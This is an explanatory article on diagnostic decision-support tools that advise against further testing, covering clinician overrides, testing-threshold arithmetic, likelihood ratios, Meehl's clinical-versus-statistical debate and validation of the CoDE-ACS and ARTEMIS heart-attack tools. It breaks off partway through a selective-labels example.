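# Diagnostic decision support that advises against further testing, and what happens when clinicians override it

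## What it means for a diagnostic tool to advise against another test

Diagnostic decision support is software that helps a clinician work out what is wrong with a patient. Much of it recommends tests, but some advises against them by reporting that a patient needs no further test, scan, biopsy or specialist review for the disease in question. The clinician can still order the test, which is called an override. Following the advice can harm the patient if a disease is missed, and overriding it can harm them through a needless work-up.

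A 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department with chest pain. His electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, is normal. His high-sensitivity troponin, a blood test that detects very small amounts of heart-muscle injury, is 31 nanograms per litre (ng/L), below the laboratory's cutoff of 34 for men. The hospital's software combines these results with his age and history and advises against further testing. The doctor can accept the advice and send him home, or override it by repeating the troponin test, keeping him overnight or booking a CT scan of his coronary arteries. If the advice is wrong and she follows it, he may have a heart attack at home. Overriding correct advice could mean an unnecessary night in hospital or dose of radiation, and the scan may show an unrelated abnormality that another doctor then has to investigate.

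His troponin is borderline, meaning that it is close to the cutoff and changes the probability of disease only a little. In *Adoption of high-sensitivity cardiac troponin for risk stratification*, McDermott, Kimenai and colleagues (2024) followed 137,881 patients with a possible heart attack at 13 UK hospitals. Within about 30 days, 0.5% of patients with a troponin below 5 ng/L had died or had another heart attack, compared with 2.2% of those between 5 ng/L and the cutoff and 11.4% of those above the cutoff. The man's risk is therefore real, but deaths from any cause made up most of the 2.2%, and only 0.2% of that group had another heart attack. Patients in the middle group were also much older than those below 5 ng/L, and more heart tests could not have prevented all of their deaths.

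Earlier evidence supported scanning such patients. In a cohort of 250 people, *Troponin-Guided Coronary Computed Tomographic Angiography After Exclusion of Myocardial Infarction* reported coronary artery disease in 72% of those in the middle band and 43% of those below it. European guidelines recommended that doctors consider a heart CT or a stress test for the middle group. The European Society of Cardiology's *PRESC1SE-MI and meta-analysis* summarises a later randomised trial, TARGET-CTCA, which enrolled 3,170 patients whose doctors had ruled out a heart attack and whose troponin lay in the middle band. Half were given an outpatient heart CT on top of usual care. According to the British Heart Foundation's *Study finds no benefit of heart CT scan*, 23% of the scanned group had obstructed arteries and another 42% had milder disease, and more of the scanned group went on to take preventive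 medication. Yet over about three years, 112 people in the scanned group had a heart attack or died of heart disease, against 116 in the other group.

That result is compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm, since the confidence interval runs from 27% fewer events to 23% more. It also applies only to the heart scan, at one point in care. The trial is evidence against overriding the tool to book that scan, but not against repeating the troponin because the doctor has not yet ruled out a heart attack.

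### Four kinds of tool

Scoring rules are the oldest and simplest of these tools. The HEART Pathway, which US hospitals have built into their electronic records, adds up points for the patient's history, ECG, age and risk factors. The original version recommends discharging a patient without a stress test or heart scan if the score is 3 or less and troponin is not raised, unless the patient has known coronary disease or a worrying ECG. *HEART Pathway Accelerated Diagnostic Protocol Implementation* describes a window that opens when a doctor orders a troponin for chest pain. She has to respond to it but need not use the tool, an arrangement the designers call a "soft-stop". In *The High‐Sensitivity HEART Pathway Safely Reduces Hospitalizations Regardless of Sex or Race*, Veasey, Snavely and colleagues (2024) studied a newer version at five North Carolina hospitals, where 0.3% of the patients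 it ruled out died or had a heart attack within 30 days.

Other ordering software grades the request instead of the patient. The European Society of Radiology's iGuide matches the reason for a scan against a library of clinical scenarios and rates the scan from 1 (not recommended) to 9 (highly recommended).

A machine-learning risk score replaces the points with a statistical model trained on data from past patients. *Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations* (Doudesis, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents CoDE-ACS, which combines the troponin value with age, sex, kidney function, time since the pain began and several other items to produce a score from 0 to 100 that corresponds to the probability of a heart attack. A score below 3 counts as low. The developers chose that threshold to meet accuracy targets they had set beforehand, and a hospital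 with different priorities could choose another.

Image classifiers usually output a label such as "normal" or "benign", so their advice against further testing is often implicit. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, issues reports on chest X-rays that it classifies as free of abnormality. A "normal" label means that no radiologist needs to look at the X-ray, and a "benign" label on a photograph of a mole means that no biopsy is needed.

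A clinician can type a description of a patient into a language model such as ChatGPT and get back a paragraph, which may recommend stopping testing and give reasons. The model need not provide a score or use a fixed cutoff. Researchers have compared language models' imaging suggestions with the American College of Radiology's referral criteria, but as Carriero, D'Argenzio and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Imaging Overuse*, agreement on selected scenarios does not show that a live ordering system would be safe.

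The form of the output matters to anyone considering overriding it. A doctor who sees a CoDE-ACS score of 2.8 knows that the patient was only just below the low-risk cutoff. She cannot tell this from the word "normal", and a fluent paragraph may mislead her about how close the score was.

### Why anyone wants fewer tests

Radiation is the harm that gets the most publicity. Smith-Bindman, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging*, projected that the 93 million CT scans performed in the United States in 2023 would eventually cause about 103,000 cancers. Their figures work out to roughly three cancers per 1,000 heart scans. These are estimates rather than observed cases, made by multiplying measured doses by risk rates that come largely from survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan. McCollough and Millman (2025), in *CT scanning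 and questions about benefit versus risk*, object that the projection paper and its press coverage reinforced a belief that patients should avoid CT. Studies that follow patients support a small risk. *Balancing patients' benefits and risks in computed tomography* cites about one or two extra blood cancers within 12 years for every 10,000 children scanned. Neither figure is a reason to refuse a scan to someone who may well have a dangerous disease, but both matter when that chance is already low. Below a probability of disease called the testing threshold, another test does more harm than good on average.

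False alarms and incidental findings probably affect more patients than radiation does. A false alarm is a positive result in someone who does not have the disease. An incidental finding is something the doctor was not looking for, such as a small nodule at the edge of a heart scan. Carriero and colleagues describe how an incidental finding whose meaning is unclear can lead to repeat imaging, specialist referrals, anxiety and occasionally an invasive procedure. Some incidental findings turn out to be useful, which is partly why they are hard to ignore.

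*Clinical and Economic Implications of High-Sensitivity Troponin-Informed Admission Strategies* puts suspected heart attacks and related conditions at more than 10 million US emergency visits a year, with direct costs of $5–10 billion, and in over 90% of chest pain cases doctors rule out a heart attack. Quicker or lighter testing may not relieve emergency department crowding. In PRESC1SE-MI, a trial covering 67,624 emergency presentations in 11 countries, hospitals moved from repeating the troponin test after three hours to repeating it after one. The European Society of Cardiology reports that the change was equally safe, but the median stay was 309 minutes under both schedules. The investigators suspect that patients were waiting for specialists and beds. Cancelling scans can also save less money than expected, because the hospital pays for the scanner and its staff whether or not they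 are in use.

Estimates of how much testing is unnecessary depend heavily on who judges. Singer, Saban and colleagues (2024), in *Computed tomography referral guidelines adherence in Europe*, had radiologists audit 6,734 CT referrals from seven countries against the iGuide. Of the referrals with enough information to score, on average 75% were fully appropriate, ranging from 58% in Greece to 86% in Denmark. About 8% were inappropriate, and the rest fell in between. Jing, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage*, cite a systematic review that found a median of 11.2% overuse in imaging, and other studies that estimated 20–50%.

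Experts do not agree on this either. In *Does clinical decision support system promote expert consensus for appropriate imaging referrals?*, Markus, Saban and colleagues (2023) asked two radiologists and two emergency physicians to rate 100 CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis. Based on their average ratings, 63% were appropriate. The share rose to 89% after the four had seen the iGuide's output. This is odd because the iGuide had not listed the combined scan as an option for 85 of the 100 patients. It mostly favoured a scan of the abdomen and pelvis alone.

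A scan that finds nothing is also not wasted, because it may have ruled out a condition that would have killed the patient. These percentages measure agreement with guidelines, not how many tests a hospital could drop without missing a diagnosis.

### What "99.8% safe" depends on

Four measures describe how well a tool separates patients who need a test from those who don't. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the tool clears. Negative predictive value, which developers of rule-out tools often advertise, is the share of cleared patients who don't have the disease. Yield is the share of tests performed that find the disease.

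Suppose two clinics each use a tool with 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity on 1,000 patients. In one clinic 2% of patients have the disease, and in the other 20% do.

| | 2% have the disease | 20% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 20 | 200 |
| Sick patients the tool flags | 19 | 190 |
| Sick patients the tool clears (missed cases) | 1 | 10 |
| Healthy patients the tool clears | 490 | 400 |
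| Healthy patients the tool flags (false alarms) | 490 | 400 |
| Negative predictive value | 490 of 491 (99.8%) | 400 of 410 (97.6%) |
| Yield of testing everyone flagged | 19 of 509 (3.7%) | 190 of 590 (32.2%) |

The yield row assumes that the follow-up test finds every case. The tool is the same in both columns, but it misses ten times as many people in the second clinic. A doctor who overrode the advice for every cleared patient would run 491 tests to find one missed case in the first clinic, compared with 41 in the second. A tool that is safe in one clinic may therefore be unsafe in another, and overriding it may be nearly pointless in one and quite productive in the other.

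A weak tool can also have a high negative predictive value if few patients have the disease. At 2% prevalence, a program that cleared every patient without looking at any data would have a negative predictive value of 98%. CoDE-ACS is far better than that, but low prevalence raises its negative predictive value too. Among the Scottish patients in its development data whose first troponin was below the cutoff, the group that includes the man with chest pain, a score under 3 had a negative predictive value of 99.5%. Its sensitivity in that group was 90.2%, so it missed about one heart attack in ten. The negative predictive value was still high because only 132 of those 3,799 patients had a heart attack.

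Doudesis and colleagues also tested the tool in groups with different rates of heart attack. In pooled cohorts from six countries, where 13% of patients had a heart attack, the negative predictive value of a low score was 99.6%. In a US cohort, where 4% had one, it was 99.9%. A high score was less predictive in the US cohort, where 61.5% of high-scoring patients had a heart attack, compared with 75.5% in the pooled cohorts.

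The same arithmetic applies within a single hospital. The man's pre-test probability is the estimated chance, before the next test, that he has the disease. It may be higher than the average for patients with his score if, for instance, he is grey and sweating and the software has no field for those signs. How much such a sign should change the doctor's estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the sign is in people with the disease than in people without it.

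### Two directions of override

A clinician can override a tool by ordering a test it advised against or by not ordering one it recommended. Ordering a test against advice risks a needless work-up but may catch a disease the tool missed, while forgoing a recommended test may spare the patient a needless work-up but risks missing a disease.

In Veasey and colleagues' HEART Pathway study, some clinicians discharged low-scoring patients after one normal troponin test, although the pathway called for a second. The investigators had to create a category for these cases, "nonadherent rule-outs".

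The UK troponin data show roughly how common both departures are. McDermott and colleagues found that about a third of patients with a troponin below 5 ng/L did not go home from the emergency department, while 24% of those above the cutoff did. One hospital discharged 27% of its low-risk patients and another discharged 94%. Most of these decisions may have been sound, since a patient with a low troponin may have pneumonia, and only 13.5% of those above the cutoff were diagnosed with a heart attack at that visit. But differences between patients can hardly explain such a wide gap between hospitals, so local habit must account for much of it.

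Testing against the advice is the main subject from here on, and "override" without qualification means that.

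## When another test is worth doing, and when an override can help: the theory

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer gave the standard account of when a test is worth doing in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor who suspects a disease can do nothing, treat without testing, or test and treat only if the result is positive. Pauker and Kassirer worked out the two probabilities of disease at which the best choice changes, and testing is worth doing only between them. Below the lower one, the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the higher one, the "test-treatment" threshold, she should treat without testing, because a negative result would too often be wrong.

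Clinicians are therefore right to follow advice against further testing if the patient's probability of disease is below the testing threshold, and to override it if the probability is above.

### Calculating the threshold

The testing threshold depends on five quantities. S is the test's sensitivity, and F is its false-positive rate, the share of healthy people it flags. B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, R is the harm of treating someone who does not, and r is the harm of the test itself. B, R and r must be measured on the same scale, such as lives saved and lost.

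If the patient has the disease with probability p, the test leads to useful treatment with probability p × S and to needless treatment with probability (1 − p) × F. The harm r comes with every test, whatever the result. Testing does more good than harm when

p × S × B > (1 − p) × F × R + r

and the two sides are equal at the testing threshold:

p = (F × R + r) / (F × R + S × B)

In *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, Böttcher and Felder (2025) give the same formula with different symbols and count the cost of the test as part of its harm. They trace the idea to 1884, when Peirce used a similar expression for the average profit from forecasting tornadoes.

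With illustrative values of S = 0.90, F = 0.05, B = 0.25, R = 0.02 and r = 0.003, the threshold is 0.004 / 0.226, or about 1.8%. Among 1,000 patients with a 1% risk, 10 are sick and the test finds 9 of them, which saves 2.25 lives. About 50 healthy patients get a false alarm, which leads to about one death, and the tests themselves cause three. Testing everyone therefore results in a net loss of about 1.7 lives. If the risk is 3%, the test finds 27 sick patients and saves 6.75 lives with almost the same harm, a net gain of about 2.8 lives.

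Most of the harm in this example comes from the test itself. Doubling r would raise the threshold to 3.1%, and a harmless test would lower it only to 0.4%, because a test is useless if the doctor would not treat the patient even after a positive result. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* derives the testing threshold from this point, starting with the probability at which a doctor who had no test would begin treatment, which is 7.4% with the values above. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 18 (0.90 / 0.05), which raises a probability of 0.4% to 7.4%. Patients who started lower would stay untreated whatever the test showed. The test-treatment threshold, at the upper end of the range, is about 36%.

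Doctors use a testing threshold of about 1.8% for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, a trial protocol, cites a calculation, made with Pauker and Kassirer's method, that patients with a risk below 1.8% should not have a D-dimer test. A normal result on this blood test makes a clot very unlikely in patients already at low risk. Taking blood does little harm, but a positive result leads to CT pulmonary angiography, a scan for the clot, which does more harm than good at such a low risk.

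In 2004 Kline and colleagues devised the PERC rule to identify patients who could skip the blood test. It has eight criteria, including an age under 50, a pulse below 100 and no previous clot. Of the patients who met all eight and whom doctors had already judged to be at low risk, 1.4% had a clot. The confidence interval ran from 0.5% to 3%, so the true rate could have been on either side of the threshold.

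A threshold such as 1.8% is only approximate, because B, R and r are hard to measure. Halving B in the example nearly doubles the threshold, to 3.5%. Pauker and Kassirer also gave every patient the same B and R, whereas Böttcher and Felder let them vary from patient to patient. Some patient features change both the probability of disease and B or R, which *The threshold model revisited* treats as a separate case. Old age, for instance, makes both a lung clot and bleeding from blood thinners more likely.

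### What a borderline result does to the probability

The odds of disease after a test equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio of the result, a calculation that works with odds but not with probabilities. *Likelihood ratios* explains that a doctor can repeat the multiplication for each further test.

A patient with a 10% probability of disease has odds of 1 to 9. A clearly negative result with a likelihood ratio of 0.1 lowers the probability to 1.1%, below the threshold of 1.8%. A borderline result with a likelihood ratio of 0.8 lowers it only to 8.2%, so the patient still needs another test. If both results are below the cutoff, a tool that records results only as positive or negative will record both as negative.

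The table shows how this can affect 1,000 such patients, of whom 100 are sick. The numbers are invented to fit the two likelihood ratios.

| Result | Sick | Healthy | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear negative | 7 | 630 | 1.1% |
| Borderline | 8 | 90 | 8.2% |
| Everyone filed as "negative" | 15 | 720 | 2.0% |

Borderline patients make up 13% of the negatives but more than half of the missed cases. The combined figure of 2.0% therefore understates the risk for them and overstates it for the other patients. It is just above the testing threshold, so a doctor who knew only that the result was negative would have grounds to test all 735 patients, although 637 of them do not need it.

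A tool can avoid this by giving each range of values its own likelihood ratio. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* describes calculating this ratio by dividing the share of sick people whose results fall in the range by the share of healthy people whose results do.

A negative result just under the cutoff can raise the probability of disease. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* gives the example of a test whose results follow a bell curve in both healthy and sick people, with the averages one standard deviation apart. The probability of disease before the test is 20%. The most informative single cutoff has a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 75%, so the average risk after a negative result is 11%. But a patient whose value is just below the cutoff has a risk of about 23%, because values at that point are slightly more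 common in sick people than in healthy people.

Borderline results in real patients can be more reassuring than that. Yıldırım, Bektaş and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Near‐Threshold Age‐Adjusted D‐Dimer for Suspected Pulmonary Embolism*, studied 979 patients aged 50 or over who had both a D-dimer test and a scan. The D-dimer cutoff rises with age, and 130 patients had a result within 0.1 micrograms per millilitre of the cutoff for their age, above or below. Of these, 7.7% had a clot, compared with 16.5% of all 979, which works out to a likelihood ratio of about 0.4. The rate was higher among borderline patients aged 80 or over, but there were only seven of them, two of whom had a clot.

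These rates are probably higher than those in ordinary practice. The study included only patients who had a scan, and doctors are more likely to scan someone with a nearly normal D-dimer if something else about the patient worries them.

### When an override helps

Suppose a tool estimates that a man with chest pain has a 1% risk, which is below the 1.8% threshold for testing. If the estimate is right and his doctor knows nothing more, the test will do more harm than good on average. But the doctor may know something the estimate leaves out, for example that he is grey and sweating.

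If the sign has a likelihood ratio of 3, it raises his risk from 1% to 2.9%, and she should order the test. A ratio of 1.5 would raise it only to 1.5%, and she should not order the test, even though her observation is correct and makes the disease more likely. In general, she should order the test when the likelihood ratio of what she knows exceeds the odds at the threshold divided by the odds from the tool, which is about 1.8 here.

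The closer the tool's estimate is to the threshold, the less information she needs to add. If the estimate is 1.5%, a likelihood ratio of 1.2 would be enough, while at 0.2% she would need a ratio of about 9.

All of this assumes that the tool has not already used the finding. If the man's description of his pain has already raised his score, and the doctor then overrides the advice because the description worries her, she counts it twice and believes his risk is 2.9% when it is still 1%.

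Overlap can also be partial. Sweating may be more common in patients with a fast pulse. If so, and the tool has already counted the pulse, sweating adds less information than its published likelihood ratio suggests. Böttcher and Felder assume in their calculations that test results are independent given the patient's disease status. They describe this assumption as common in the field but warn that real results may be correlated. A doctor needs the likelihood ratio for patients whom the tool does not distinguish from one another, but published studies seldom report it, so she usually has to guess.

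An override can also be right when the doctor has no extra information about the probability of disease. If she can use ultrasound instead of CT, and r falls from 0.003 to 0.001, the threshold drops to 0.9% and the patient with a 1% risk is above it. The tool may also be badly calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities do not match how often the disease occurs. If 2% of the patients it scores at 1% have the disease, testing all of them would do slightly more good than harm. An individual doctor would struggle to notice this, because she would need to follow several hundred patients to tell 1% from 2%.

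### Why a low yield does not show that overrides are wasteful

Researchers often judge overrides by their yield, as in studies of lung scans that doctors ordered against a tool's advice. Suppose the scans a tool recommended find a clot in 15% of patients, and the scans it advised against find one in 3%. The tool is meant to sort patients by risk, so if it works at all, the scans it advises against will have a lower yield. The gap is evidence that the tool can rank patients, but it does not show whether the lower-yield scans were worth doing.

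Whether the overrides helped depends on how their yield compares with the yield expected at the testing threshold. At a threshold of 1.8%, a test with 90% sensitivity finds the disease in about 1.6% of patients tested. The overrides' yield of 3% is well above that, so with the values used here, they did more good than harm on average. A yield of 1% would suggest the opposite, even if the recommended scans had found a clot in only 2% of patients.

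An average yield above the threshold doesn't show that every override scan was worth doing. In a hundred override scans, all the clots might be in twenty patients with an obvious reason for concern, and the other eighty would have been scanned for nothing. Nor does the average show that the doctors chose well. If 3% of all the patients the tool cleared had a clot, the doctors could have done as well by picking patients at random. To check this, researchers need the rate of disease among patients whose doctors accepted the advice. Most of those patients never had the scan, so researchers can only estimate the rate from what happened to them later.

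### Meehl and the broken leg

Psychologists have long asked whether doctors can recognise the exceptions. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared formulas with expert judgment and concluded that the formula would never do worse than the expert. He limited the claim to questions with a few possible answers, where the expert and the formula have the same information.

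*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews the evidence comparing formulas with experts. The earliest study Meehl found was of parole in Illinois in the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored 1,000 prisoners by adding up 21 yes-or-no factors, such as whether the man had ever held a job. Of the men his score marked as likely to keep their parole, 86% did, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. Of those it marked as likely to break parole, 51% did, compared with 30% and 51% for the same two psychiatrists. A meta-analysis in 2000 covered 136 such comparisons from various fields. Formulas were ahead by at least five percentage points in 46% of them, the two were roughly level in 48%, and experts were clearly ahead in fewer than 6%.

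Recht argues that this result is close to inevitable given how the contest works. Take all the patients who look identical in the data, and call the share of them who have the disease q. A forecaster gives each of them the same probability p and pays a penalty equal to the squared error. The average penalty is

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²

which is smallest when p = q. The best possible forecast is therefore the rate of disease in that group, and estimating rates is what statistical formulas do. A doctor with the same data who puts the risk at 3% when the rate is 1% will score worse on average, however experienced she is. The formula has to estimate q from past patients, so it keeps its advantage only while new patients resemble them. Recht notes that medical risk scores can go unchanged for decades although they lose their accuracy within years.

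The proof does not apply to a doctor who has extra information, and Meehl knew this. In his example, a formula predicts that a Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on Friday, because he goes on 90% of Fridays. But Glotz has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula, because it doesn't account for the injury.

In medicine, a "broken leg" would be a finding that the tool doesn't take into account and that has a very high or very low likelihood ratio. Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice such findings, but he wanted someone to count how often they were right when they claimed to have seen one. In the terms used above, a doctor's feeling that "this one is different" is a test, and researchers can measure its likelihood ratio. Some cohort studies of clinicians' hunches have tried to do this.

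In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in *Science* that people see too many exceptions to a formula's conclusions. Clinicians who were free to depart from the formula made more wrong changes than right ones, so they would have done better to follow it every time.

This is a serious objection to overriding, but it carries less weight when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose a doctor overrides the tool for ten patients whose risk it puts at 1%. In four of them she has seen a real sign that raises the risk to 2.9%, and in the other six she has imagined it. She is wrong more often than right, but the average risk of the ten is about 1.8%, and the benefits of testing them roughly equal the drawbacks. If she had imagined the sign in fewer than six, overriding would be the better policy. But if she thought she saw such a sign in half her patients, her hunches would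 soon be worthless.

### How medical rules compare with doctors' own judgment

Much of Meehl's evidence comes from outside medicine. In medicine, researchers surprisingly rarely compare decision aids with doctors' unaided judgment. Schriger, Elder and Cooper (2017), in *Structured Clinical Decision Aids Are Seldom Compared With Subjective Physician Judgment*, reviewed 18 years of *Annals of Emergency Medicine* and found 131 prospective studies of decision aids, a term they used for single tests as well as formal rules. Only 15 of the studies made this comparison. They added six comparisons published elsewhere, and the aid was superior in two of the 21.

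The emergency physician Justin Morgenstern uses these figures in his essay *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine* (2023). He adds that doctors did better than the aid in 29% of the comparisons, and that the results were equal or mixed in 46%. He suspects that even these figures make the aids look better than they are, because researchers who have developed a rule have little incentive to publish a comparison in which it did worse than doctors. That is plausible, though he offers no direct evidence. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* reports that some researchers want rules compared with clinical judgment during development, since a rule that adds nothing to judgment would not need a trial.

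*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found 46 comparisons between rules and clinicians in 31 studies from across medicine, about half of them on blood clots in the lungs or legs. The review counted how many patients each method cleared and how many of the cleared patients turned out to have the disease. In 36 comparisons the rule and the clinicians missed a similar proportion, and in nine of those the rule cleared more patients. The rule missed a larger proportion in eight comparisons and a smaller proportion in two, but in neither of those two did it also clear more patients.

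Sanders and colleagues think that most of the differences between rules and doctors arise because they use different cut-offs. In one study of 8,138 patients with a possible lung clot, for example, the PERC rule cleared 24%, of whom 1.3% had a clot. Clinicians put 67% in their lowest risk group, of whom 3.0% had a clot. The rule was safer, but the clinicians spared more people a test, so which was better depends on the testing threshold. At the calculated threshold of 1.8%, the clinicians' low-risk group as a whole still needed a D-dimer test, while the PERC group did not.

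These results do not refute Meehl's claim, which was about forecasters with the same information. A doctor at the bedside can see things that nobody entered into the rule. Sanders and colleagues also rated 27 of the 31 studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. In many of them, researchers worked out the rule's result afterwards, possibly knowing who had the disease, which would favour the rule. In most comparisons, clinicians had filled in a structured form before giving their opinion, which may have sharpened their judgment.

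Most of the 46 comparisons also tested the rule against doctors working without it, whereas a doctor who overrides a tool has already seen its advice. Only five involved clinicians who had the rule's result and could depart from it.

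## Tests on stored patient records: how trained tools handle borderline results

Developers usually first test a machine-learning tool on the stored records of patients whose diagnosis they already know, and count how often its advice would have been wrong. Nearly all the evidence on CoDE-ACS, the heart-attack score from 0 to 100, comes from tests like this. How well such a tool handles borderline patients depends on the choices its developers make at each step of training.

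### From past patients to advice

Doudesis and colleagues trained CoDE-ACS on troponin values and 12 other items, including heart rate, blood pressure and signs of poor blood supply on the ECG. The tool uses the exact troponin value, so it can treat 31 ng/L differently from 6 ng/L, although both are below the cutoff of 34 ng/L for men. This should help with patients like the 58-year-old man with chest pain. But the tool records chest pain only as present or absent, so it cannot distinguish a crushing pain that spreads to the jaw from a brief stab.

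Each past patient also needs a label, the diagnosis the tool should learn to predict. The training data covered 10,038 patients at ten Scottish hospitals. If a patient's troponin ever went above the cutoff, two clinicians independently reviewed the case, and a third settled disagreements. They used the standard definition of a heart attack, which requires a troponin above the cutoff. The label therefore still depends on the fixed cutoff, even though the tool treats troponin as a continuous value. By this definition, the man has not had a heart attack if his second troponin is 33, but he may have had one if it is 36.

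The label also leaves out type 2 heart attacks, in which the heart runs short of oxygen for a reason other than a blocked artery, such as anaemia or a very fast pulse. Among the patients later used to check the tool, 8,664 had a first troponin below the cutoff. Of these, 267 had a heart attack that the label covers, and another 132 had a type 2 heart attack. In the main analysis, clearing any of those 132 patients counted as correct.

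Choi, Seyam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* that the clinicians who assigned the labels relied on some of the same information that the tool takes as input, such as chest pain and ECG changes. Some of the agreement between the tool and the labels therefore comes from this overlap. The cardiologist John McEvoy raised a related objection in MDedge's *Machine-learning model improves MI diagnosis*, asking why the tool should predict a heart attack if its inputs are enough to diagnose one directly.

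Some developers use cheaper labels, such as billing codes. In *Validating Acute Coronary Syndrome ICD Codes as Training Labels for Clinical AI*, Amponsah, Bunney and colleagues (2026) checked the codes for acute coronary syndrome, which covers heart attacks and unstable angina, in 619,599 emergency visits. The treating team had diagnosed the syndrome in only 72.4% of the visits with such a code. In most of the others, doctors had suspected it and then ruled it out. A tool trained on these codes would learn to classify some healthy patients with worrying presentations as sick, and would probably recommend more tests for similar patients. Amponsah and colleagues consider the codes suitable for screening tools, where missing a case is worse than a false alarm.

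The next step is to fit a model that turns the inputs into a probability. CoDE-ACS uses a method called XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees. Each tree sorts patients with yes-or-no questions, for example whether troponin is above 12 ng/L, and adds or subtracts points depending on the answers. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The tool converts the total, z, into a probability:

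p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of −3.4 gives a probability of 3.2%, and a total of −3.5 gives 2.9%.

Doudesis and colleagues fitted one model for patients whose first troponin was above the cutoff and another for those below it, so men with values of 33 and 36 get their scores from different models. The model for patients below the cutoff was trained on 3,799 people, of whom 132 had a heart attack. About three quarters of the 3,799 had a troponin of 7 ng/L or less. The remaining patients, roughly 950, were spread across the rest of the range up to the cutoff, and few of them can have closely resembled a man with a value of 31.

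Finally, the developers choose cutoffs that turn the probability into advice. Among patients with a first troponin below the laboratory's cutoff, Doudesis and colleagues found that a score cutoff of 3 would clear the most people while meeting their targets of a 99.5% negative predictive value and 90% sensitivity. They based these targets partly on an international survey of doctors about acceptable risk. A similar search for patients who very probably had a heart attack gave a cutoff of 61. Scores below 3 are low, scores from 3 to 60 are intermediate and lead to a second troponin test, and scores of 61 or more are high. Taking a patient's pulse a minute later might change the score from 2.9 to 3.1, which would mean the patient has to stay instead of going home.

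### What the tool did with new patients

Doudesis and colleagues tested CoDE-ACS on 10,286 patients from seven earlier studies. It put 61% of them in the low band after one troponin test. A fixed rule cleared 27%, because it required a troponin below 5 ng/L, an ECG without signs of poor blood supply and more than three hours since the symptoms began. The negative predictive value was 99.6% for the tool and 99.7% for the rule. After a second troponin test, 72% of patients were in CoDE-ACS's low band, 15% were in the high band and 13% were still intermediate.

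Later deaths also differed by band:

| Score after the first test | Share of patients | Cardiac death within 30 days | Cardiac death within a year | Death from any cause within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (below 3) | 61% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Intermediate (3–60) | 29% | 0.5% | 2.8% | 6.1% |
| High (61 or more) | 10% | 1.8% | 4.2% | 6.7% |

Patients in the intermediate band died within a year almost as often as those in the high band. An intermediate score neither confirms nor rules out a heart attack, and many of these patients are seriously ill either way.

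With an overall sensitivity of 97.9%, the tool missed about 27 of the 1,299 heart attacks. But 1,032 of the 1,299 patients had a first troponin above the cutoff, so their doctors would have been unlikely to send them home. If nearly all the misses were among the other 267 patients, as seems likely, CoDE-ACS missed about one in ten of the heart attacks that the first troponin test did not flag, which matches its rate in the training data.

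Boeddinghaus, Doudesis and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for myocardial infarction compared to guideline recommended diagnostic pathways*, compared the tool with three pathways that use fixed troponin cutoffs at fixed times. Two come from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC), and the third, High-STEACS, is Scottish. The comparison covered 4,105 patients, of whom 14% had a heart attack. They appear to come from APACE, a study that had also supplied more than half of the earlier validation patients, so this was not a fully independent check. The results after a second troponin test were:

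| Pathway | Cleared | Negative predictive value | Flagged as high risk | Left in observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDE-ACS, second test at 1 hour | 65% | 99.7% | 19% | 16% |
| CoDE-ACS, second test at 2 hours | 68% | 99.7% | 18% | 14% |
| ESC, second test at 1 hour | 49% | 100% | 20% | 31% |
| ESC, second test at 2 hours | 53% | 100% | 19% | 28% |
| High-STEACS | 71% | 99.7% | 29% | 0% |

CoDE-ACS left about half as many patients in observation as the ESC pathways did. High-STEACS left none, but fewer than half of the patients it flagged had a heart attack, compared with about two thirds of those CoDE-ACS flagged.

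The review *Acute coronary syndromes* raises a safety concern about CoDE-ACS because the ESC pathway has a higher negative predictive value. With a second test at one hour, CoDE-ACS cleared about 650 more patients than the ESC pathway and missed about eight heart attacks, while the ESC pathway missed one at most. Observing those extra patients would therefore find roughly one heart attack in every 80 or 90 people. That yield is low but may still be worthwhile, because another blood test does much less harm than a scan.

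ARTEMIS, a similar tool developed in Hamburg, clears only patients whose estimated risk is below 0.5%. *Diagnostic accuracy of a machine learning algorithm* (2024) reports a test on 2,560 patients from the United States and Australia, using one bedside troponin measurement. ARTEMIS cleared 35.1% of them, compared with 15.2% and 13.8% under European and American single-test rules. Its negative predictive value was 99.96%, counting missed type 2 heart attacks as errors. The lower end of the confidence interval was 99.64%, so as many as one in 280 cleared patients could have a missed heart attack.

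### Selective labels

Researchers know the true diagnosis mainly for patients doctors chose to test. This gap in the training data, known as selective labels, matters a great deal for borderline patients because doctors test only some of them.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a borderline troponin, and doctors do further tests only on the 500 who worry them, all over 60. Of these, 50 have the disease. Among the 500 younger patients, 10 have it, but nobody tests them, so their records don't show it. If a model is trained on these records, its predictions for younger patients depend on how researchers handle the missing results.

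| | Older half, tested | Younger half, not tested |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of disease | 10% | 2% |
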